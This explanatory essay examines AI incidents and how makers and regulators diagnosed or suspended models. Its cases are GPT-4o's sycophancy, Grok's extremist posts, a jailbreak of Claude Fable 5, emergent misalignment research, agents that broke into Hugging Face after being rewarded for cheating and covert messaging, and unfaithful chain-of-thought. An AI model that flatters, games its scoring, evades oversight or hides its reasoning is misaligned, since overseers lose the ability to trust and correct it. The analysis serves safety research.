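Waymo could keep its cars off roads likely to flood because it knew where the danger was. People ask chatbots about all kinds of subjects, so a chatbot's maker can seldom restrict its use precisely enough to avoid a danger. But the maker can often restore the previous version for every user within a day or so, which makes withdrawing a bad update far less disruptive than grounding an aircraft.

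A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Its maker can change its behaviour through training, which alters the model's learned weights, or through a system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before a user's message. A system prompt affects the replies without changing the weights. Separate filters can also block a request or an answer. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's problems mainly to training, xAI attributed Grok's to the prompt, and the dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 concerned its filters.

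### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as seeking people's approval above all else. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

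OpenAI decided within three days to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday as an interim measure, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The account doesn't give the number or rate of harmful replies. OpenAI published its first explanation only after the rollback.

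OpenAI did not need much evidence to withdraw the GPT-4o update, because users lost a version they had had for only a few days and got back the one before it. C in the earlier formula was therefore close to zero. The earlier version also makes it easy to find a background rate, which the CDC had to estimate from hospital records for RotaShield. Engineers can ask both versions the same questions and count how often each one flatters the user.

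Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, had generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for. OpenAI relied on the measurements and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and it is understandable that people find it risky to rely on a qualitative judgment.

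Those hundreds of signals were less reassuring than they sound, because if people like flattery, a test of whether they like a model will favour one that flatters them. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, so the user trial measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. The trial was no more independent than Valisure's heated test, which created some of the NDMA it was supposed to measure.

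### How far OpenAI showed the cause

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of May 2 describes how this could have happened. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' ratings, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

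A small example with invented numbers shows why a change in weighting could matter so much. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, and the user-rating signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the main signal has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, training favours the honest reply only when

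2w > 3(1 − w), or w > 0.6.

When the weight drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the honest reply goes from winning by half a point to losing by half a point, even though neither signal has changed. Each signal might look sensible on its own.

The mechanism is plausible, but OpenAI did not demonstrate it. In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI wrote that several changes, including ones involving feedback, memory and fresher data, "may have played a part" when combined. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

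The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, since it arrived with the update and, by OpenAI's account, replies were more balanced after the update was removed. To find out which part was responsible, engineers would have to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes and measure the flattery each time. Three changes allow eight combinations, and OpenAI reported results for at most two of them, the update and its predecessor. It was in much the same position as the managers of Hill's nickel refinery, who removed the danger without knowing which change had done it.

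OpenAI could restore the old version without knowing why the new one had failed, but preventing the next failure might require that knowledge. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Stopping a model before release is even less disruptive than restoring an old version, because nobody depends on the model yet.

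### Grok's public replies

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok, a chatbot that answers in public when users of the social network X tag it. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped its public replies that evening, although people could still use the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The company reinstated Grok's account on Saturday, four days later, Dataconomy (2025) reported.

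As with GM's broken wheels, the expected number of inappropriate posts from Grok was practically zero, and xAI did not wait for a diagnosis. In its first statement, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI mentioned removing the posts and blocking hate speech but gave no cause.

Musk partly blamed the users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". GM had made a similar argument about owners who overloaded their trucks, and the argument is no better here. People on X often try to provoke chatbots, so a maker should expect it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that in some cases nobody had prompted Grok to make Nazi references.

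xAI published an unusually specific explanation with its apology. A code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly brought outdated instructions back into use, and it was live for 16 hours. Staff looked for the instructions responsible by running ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to see whether its behaviour changes, and identified three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these passages led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

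OpenAI did not report an experiment of this kind. Such an experiment is much quicker to run on a prompt than on training, because staff can delete a line and ask the same question again within minutes. But xAI's explanation, as Engadget quotes it, contains no results from such a test. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a convincing ablation would give the share of replies that endorsed extremism with each passage present and with it removed. Outsiders could not run the faulty system, and the corrected prompt that xAI published doesn't let them check what the old one caused.

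### Whether the prompt was the whole cause

Even a perfect ablation would show only that the instructions mattered in that model. The same three passages might have made another chatbot rude without making it praise Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, as saying that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. He also pointed out that xAI had partly trained Grok on posts from X, which can be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories. The instructions may therefore have triggered something that Grok had learned in training.

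Another possible trigger was a change xAI made to Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The timing favours xAI's explanation, because the posts that drew the outcry came within a day of the July 7 update. But both changes pushed Grok in the same direction, and neither may have been enough alone to cause the posts.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly begun using its next model, Grok 4, and thought the repair would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. She was guessing, since xAI had not yet published its explanation, but Musk later gave some support to the idea that the prompt was not the only problem. On July 12, the day of the apology, he wrote that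 he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He was complaining about how hard it was to avoid both left-wing replies and "mechahitler", so he may have meant the general difficulty of adjusting Grok rather than the events of July 8. Still, his post is hard to reconcile with the view that removing three passages solved the problem.

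xAI removed the outdated code, "refactored the entire system" and said it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posted it. It had also released Grok 4 on July 9. If the Nazi posts stopped, any of these changes could have been the reason, so Grok's later behaviour could not show whether the outdated code had caused them.

Grok had also failed this way before. In February, users found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI engineer blamed on an employee. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to change it without review. By July, the earliest cause worth correcting was perhaps the way xAI checked its changes, since a few hundred trial replies to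 hostile posts might have exposed the fault before the update went live. xAI nevertheless assessed its own repair, and no outside body had to approve Grok's return.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous.

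At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred foreign nationals from using both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded that his access ended at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours later. Anthropic's other models stayed available. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

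The government's reasons for the order are not entirely clear. The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026) attributes it to national security concerns, and Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specifics. By the company's account, officials acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 26 that the negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working on standards for security assessments. These statements show what the government wanted from Anthropic, but not how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak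 was.

The US government was more open about its reasons for a later order removing the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from most civilian agencies. Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* quotes an official notice, made public in October 2026, which says that prompts from government staff could carry sensitive data to China and that researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Much of the notice concerns what "may" happen, but critics can at least examine each step of the reasoning.

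The order on Fable 5 also fitted the reported danger poorly. It restricted only foreigners, although Americans could have used the jailbreak too, and there was no need to restrict foreigners if the jailbreak was harmless. The order was probably worded this way because export controls govern what foreigners may obtain. But Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so the model was suspended for everyone.

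### A demonstration as evidence

When the government acted, the evidence was a reproducible demonstration, meaning that someone had made the product do something it should not do, in a way that others could repeat. No one had reported a victim, so there was no count of harms to compare with an expected count, and no published explanation showed why the classifiers had missed the requests.

A demonstration has advantages over a statistical signal. Repeating it rules out a fluke, and publicity cannot inflate the result as it inflated the complaints about X-cars. How often a failure occurs also matters less when people are trying to cause it. Ordinary owners don't try to make a phone battery short-circuit, but an attacker will look for the one request in a million that gets past a filter and then use it again. A safeguard that almost never fails in ordinary use can therefore still be useless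 against an attacker.

However, a demonstration proves only that the product can be made to fail. Like a count, it needs a comparison, in this case with what happens when someone tries the same thing with other products. NHTSA's film of a spinning X-car was a demonstration too, but tests of competing cars showed that the X-car was no worse.

Anthropic objected, in essence, that the government had not made this comparison. The company tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used one of them instead. By this argument, a halt would prevent almost no harm, so H in the earlier formula was close to zero. *US orders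 Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company called the action disproportionate.

The objection is strong for the behaviour that the Amazon researchers demonstrated, but weaker as a reply to the worry that the technique might unlock more. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so its classifiers were an important barrier between the public and abilities that weaker models lacked. Finding one way past them was some evidence that there were others. Anthropic answered that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and only got through requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. This is a reasonable account of one jailbreak, but the company was judging its own product, and failing to get a dangerous result from a technique does not prove that nobody else could.

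On the evening of June 12, three days after the launch, an official could reasonably have wanted to know more before leaving the model online. The argument for a suspension weakened as test results came in. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the suspension had to last until the new ones were ready.

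### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should make them act, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for
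- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily someone could obtain the technique

The criteria correspond fairly well to the formula for deciding on a halt. Capability gain and breadth concern the size of the harm, while ease and discoverability concern how soon and how likely it is. The draft does not say at what score a model should be taken offline, so an official would still have to choose a threshold. Anthropic wrote the draft just after a suspension it considered unjustified, and by its own tests the Amazon jailbreak would score low on capability gain. That doesn't make the criteria wrong, and without something like them any jailbreak could justify a suspension. Anthropic says making a model immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

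### What brought Fable 5 back

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, nearly three weeks after suspending it. The main change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

After the demonstration, both sides could easily test the repair by trying the same technique again. As with Boeing's steel enclosure, the repair did not depend on explaining the original failure. But the test gives little evidence about techniques that nobody has tried. Even if 99% of attempts are blocked, an attacker who keeps trying may eventually get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would get through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The harm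 would then depend on the content of the few answers that get through, which Anthropic says are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Since the repair, the classifier has blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about restricted coding tasks and about basic biology questions the model no longer answered. The case also affected OpenAI, which gave the US government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. On June 26 the company was limiting an early release to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

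### Talkie and the app store

In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, a Chinese-developed app for conversations with invented AI characters, from its App Store worldwide after reports that the characters had sent sexual messages to children. *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) puts the app's monthly users at 11 million. The known evidence was a handful of cases, including that of a 12-year-old girl, rather than an estimate of how often this happened.

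The App Store rated Talkie for adults only, but new users only had to pick an age group, according to ČT24's *Apple stáhl z obchodu AI společníka Talkie. Mladistvým posílal sexuálně laděné zprávy*. That explains how children could receive sexual messages from its characters, without any research into why the model wrote them. A working age check would keep most children away from the messages, whatever produced them, and Apple could test one by trying to register as a child.

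Anthropic's objection is much stronger for a jailbreak than for Talkie. An attacker who loses one model will look for another that can do the same job, so removing only one prevents little harm. Talkie's makers could also have pointed to other apps with similar faults. ČT24 reports that, according to New York's attorney general, an account registered to a 14-year-old on a rival app, Character.AI, gained access to sexual role-play and instructions for making weapons. But the 12-year-old on Talkie was not necessarily looking for sexual messages, and removing the app that sends them may protect her even if a dozen others would have done the same.

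## How far a language model's failure can be explained

Apple could remove Talkie without knowing why its characters wrote sexual messages to a child. An engineer who wants to repair a model or predict its next failure needs to know more about the cause. The fault may lie in the software around the model, such as the programs that pass a user's message to a server. A particular input may trigger the failure, and the model may have learned the behaviour in training. Researchers may also be able to show which computation inside the network produced the bad answer.

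More than one of these four levels of explanation can apply to the same failure. For example, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions in its prompt, but Grok may have responded to those instructions that way because of something it had learned in training.

### Faults in the surrounding software

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs, none of them in the models' learned weights.

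From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

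The second bug, a configuration error on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third appeared when a code change the same week exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and other software then picks one of the likely words. The compiler fault sometimes removed the most likely word before that pick.

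Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from the normal variation in feedback, because users also complain about normal answers. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.03%. If 16% do, it rises to 1.64%, which is much easier to notice.

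Anthropic began to investigate in late August. Its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on September 12 that the company had identified the root causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. The usual tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

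Anthropic also made a mistake similar to Samsung's first battery diagnosis. In December 2024 it added a workaround for an earlier fault that sometimes dropped the most likely word. Its engineers removed the workaround the following August because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler fault.

Once engineers understood the fault, they could reproduce it in a short piece of code and show that the same code gave correct results on another type of chip. This is about as complete as an explanation of a language model's failure gets. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution, which presumably caused little disruption because the older code still worked.

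### Inputs that trigger a failure

If the software works properly, an investigator can look for a cause of the failure in the input. A simple experiment is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with added text that suggests one of the answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which such hints significantly shifted models' answers.

The two versions differ only in the hint, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the hint. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 20% of the time without the hint (E) and 60% of the time with it (O). By the formula used for the X-car skids, (O − E)/O, the hint accounts for 40/60, or two-thirds, of the wrong answers the model gives with it. Researchers can measure E by asking the same model the question without the hint as many times as they like.

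This kind of explanation is enough to justify deleting a line from a prompt or blocking a type of request. But it does not show why the model follows hints, so an engineer can't be sure that a reworded or quite different hint won't have the same effect.

### Causes in training

The best-known experiments on this question use fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In the first of them, in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

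*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two control experiments that help explain the result. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not turn malicious, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also did not turn malicious when the examples presented the code as educational, so the flawed code can't have been the whole cause. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples was giving people bad code for no good reason.

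In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. They then asked every copy 44 test questions. A grading model counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

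Training on either kind of wrong advice made the model misbehave, but training on correct advice did not. One copy was trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance. When the researchers asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The team also varied the share of bad examples in the training data, and misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. Retraining easily reversed it. After 35 short training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of a misaligned model's answers still counted as misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%, although it was unrelated to the original fault. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely than the one retrained on secure code to write insecure code, the habit that had produced the misalignment.

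This is the kind of evidence Hill considered decisive, and it is much easier to get in a laboratory than after a real failure. The researchers knew what they had added to the training and could repeat the training with one thing changed. OpenAI reported no such comparison for the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that case. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned even though the grader gave it only scores, not examples of bad answers to copy. A badly chosen reward can therefore have much wider effects than its designers would guess from reading it.

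### The computation inside the model

As text passes through a neural network, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these activations into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers usually choose a feature's name by reading the texts in which it is most active.

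Wang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From 1,000 features that had become more active on the test questions, they selected the ten with the strongest effect on misbehaviour. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Its activity increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one in the comparison.

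That separation is only a correlation. A feature might become active because the model is already producing a malicious answer, much as a fire can weld a heater's contacts. To find out, the researchers changed the feature directly, a technique called steering:

a′ = a + s × d

Here a is the list of activations, d is the feature's direction and s is the strength of the change. The question and the model's weights stay the same. The original GPT-4o began to give malicious answers when s was positive, and the misaligned models gave fewer of them when s was negative.

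Adding the feature shows that it can produce the misbehaviour in a model that had none. Subtracting it shows that the misaligned models depended on it at least in part. Even a perfect correlation could not have shown either, because the feature might have been a by-product, in which case changing it should have made no difference to the answers.

Steering does not show that the toxic persona feature fully explains the misbehaviour. Steering with this feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though a feature linked to sarcasm could produce those errors. No misaligned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. Strong steering can also push a network into states it would never reach by itself, so the researchers limited the strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

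Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text it first trained on. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the villains, since they are likely to give bad advice, and the model picks up their other habits too. The paper calls this a "plausible explanation", which seems about right. The explanation links training to the feature inside the model, but the steering experiments test only the last step, from the feature to the answers.

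The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. This is the most interesting result for anyone deciding whether to release a model, because a company could in principle use it as an early warning of a fault that its ordinary tests miss. But models trained on 5% bad examples may never misbehave, in which case the warning would be a false alarm.

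The researchers also admit that their task was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could provoke it reliably, and were comparing models before and after a short period of narrow training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same two-way steering test to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Outsiders can download those models and check the work, which they can't do with GPT-4o.

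### What interpretability can explain in 2026

Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Its methods explain a model's successes much better than its mistakes, at least on the small task that *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, 2026) examined. In that task, GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, had to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is Anna.

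Researchers had identified several "circuits", small parts of the network that seem to do this task. They test a circuit by replacing the activity of the rest of the network with average values and checking whether the answers stay the same. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

An overall score can hide a circuit's failure to account for a model's errors. If a model is right 95% of the time, and a circuit matches 98% of the model's correct answers and 25% of its errors, the circuit matches the model about 94% of the time. But it doesn't account for three-quarters of the errors, which are what an investigator would want to explain.

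In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that differently worded prompts for the same task tend to activate different circuits. They argue that it may be hard to find one circuit that explains everything a model does on a task. If so, an engineer who has traced a failure under one wording can't assume that the same explanation holds for the next complaint, which may involve a different wording.

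*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that had parts fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones; 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts; and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing the model's behaviour by editing features. A good score on these tests is therefore little evidence that an autoencoder has found anything real. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features reappear when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start.

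The toxic persona feature has better support than a benchmark score, because strengthening it made a model misaligned and suppressing it reduced misalignment in several misaligned models. But Wang and colleagues chose it from 1,000 candidates, and a search that wide will turn up some strong results by luck. Running the same search on 1,000 random directions would help measure how much luck contributed.

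There is no single rate at which independent checks confirm an explanation, because each team tests something different. The most direct check uses a model whose rule the researchers already know. In *Pando* (2026), one set of 80 models made decisions about buying a car, using some of ten facts about it. Gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input, worked well. One of them rated the facts in a model's rule two to nine times as important as the others. Autoencoder-based methods showed only small and inconsistent differences between the two groups of facts.

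Automated explanations are also hard to grade. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes 88% of the variation in one common score, on a small model, to the choice of text and the random draw of examples. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues had AI agents explain 84 partly artificial circuits. The agents produced useful explanations, but the team concluded that "reliable validation remains the key obstacle".

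None of these tests involved a product that was failing in public while its maker decided what to do. In their published explanations, the companies attributed GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's posts and Claude's bad answers to training, the prompt and the surrounding software. It is unknown whether interpretability has ever revealed the internal cause of a deployed model's failure in time to guide a decision, because a developer may have found one without publishing it.

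### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of a cause

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives investigators something much easier to read than activations. They relied on it heavily after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

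METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs most of what the agents did, although about 7% of the transcripts contained some actions that the agents had faked, apparently as small tests. METR also used other AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, but its staff had no time to check the results in detail. According to this classification, 97 of the 100 had written that they wanted access to, or information about, the software that scored their tests.

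METR's remit did not cover how the agents came to be disposed to act this way. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training and found that some had been rewarded for similar cheating and for passing messages through channels they were not meant to use. It proposed these rewards as a cause. Some of this behaviour became more common or more serious as training went on, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI's evidence does not show that the attack would not have happened without those rewards. The control experiments with secure code did show this kind of dependence on training for emergent misalignment.

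Experiments with hints give good reason to be careful with a model's written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in its reasoning but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that helpful hints hardly affected the model. In other experiments, models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using them to answer it.

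If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention an influence, that is therefore very weak evidence that the influence was absent. An explicit plan is better evidence of why an agent acted, especially if the agent then carries it out, as many did at Hugging Face. An agent planning a long attack also probably depends more on its notes than a model answering a multiple-choice question does. Even so, the agent may also have been influenced by things it didn't write down.

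Researchers can test written reasoning the way they test a feature, by changing it and observing the effect. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same afterwards, the model probably did not depend on the part that was changed. An investigator could delete an agent's remarks about the scoring software and see whether the agent still joined the attack.

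METR could not run experiments like this on the model behind most of the attack, although they would have been the best way to study the danger. OpenAI had shut the model down after the incident to contain that danger, and told METR that even OpenAI's researchers had no access. Shortly before agreeing on its own investigation with OpenAI, METR had called for independent inquiries that would also try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs. It acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

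## What evidence should be enough to suspend an AI model

An official who has to decide this week whether to leave a model online cannot wait for a full inquiry. They may know that people have been hurt, and perhaps which kind of question triggers the harm, but will rarely know what happened inside the model. EU law now has rules for this situation, spread over several acts.

### Reports, withdrawals and lawsuits in EU law

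The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which do jobs where mistakes can seriously hurt people, and for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the system "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough and the limit is 10 days. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

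The limit on alterations matters because software is easy to overwrite. A developer can take a model offline immediately and still comply with the limit, as long as it keeps a copy that others can study. METR had no such copy when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

Article 73 took effect on August 2, 2026, but it may not matter much for a while because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 27, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The guidance is also late. The European Commission published a draft in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026.

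Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and after a death a reasonable suspicion of causation is enough to require a report. OpenAI has filed at least one report, about agents that took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the takeover happened in the spring, and the Commission would not say when the report arrived. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the break-in at Hugging Face was also reportable, but future incidents of that kind may not be.

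*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. Read literally, the milder request has the stricter test, which is odd. In practice, the Commission would probably want an evaluation before requesting a withdrawal too.

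*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission act faster in an emergency, by ordering a provider to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must find prima facie (at first sight) that the provider has broken the AI Act. A count of injuries would therefore not be enough by itself. If the provider seemed to have followed every rule, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

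The Commission could first use these powers on August 2, 2026, when the responsible unit had only 36 staff, The Next Web reported. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will probably keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and use formal powers if those fail.

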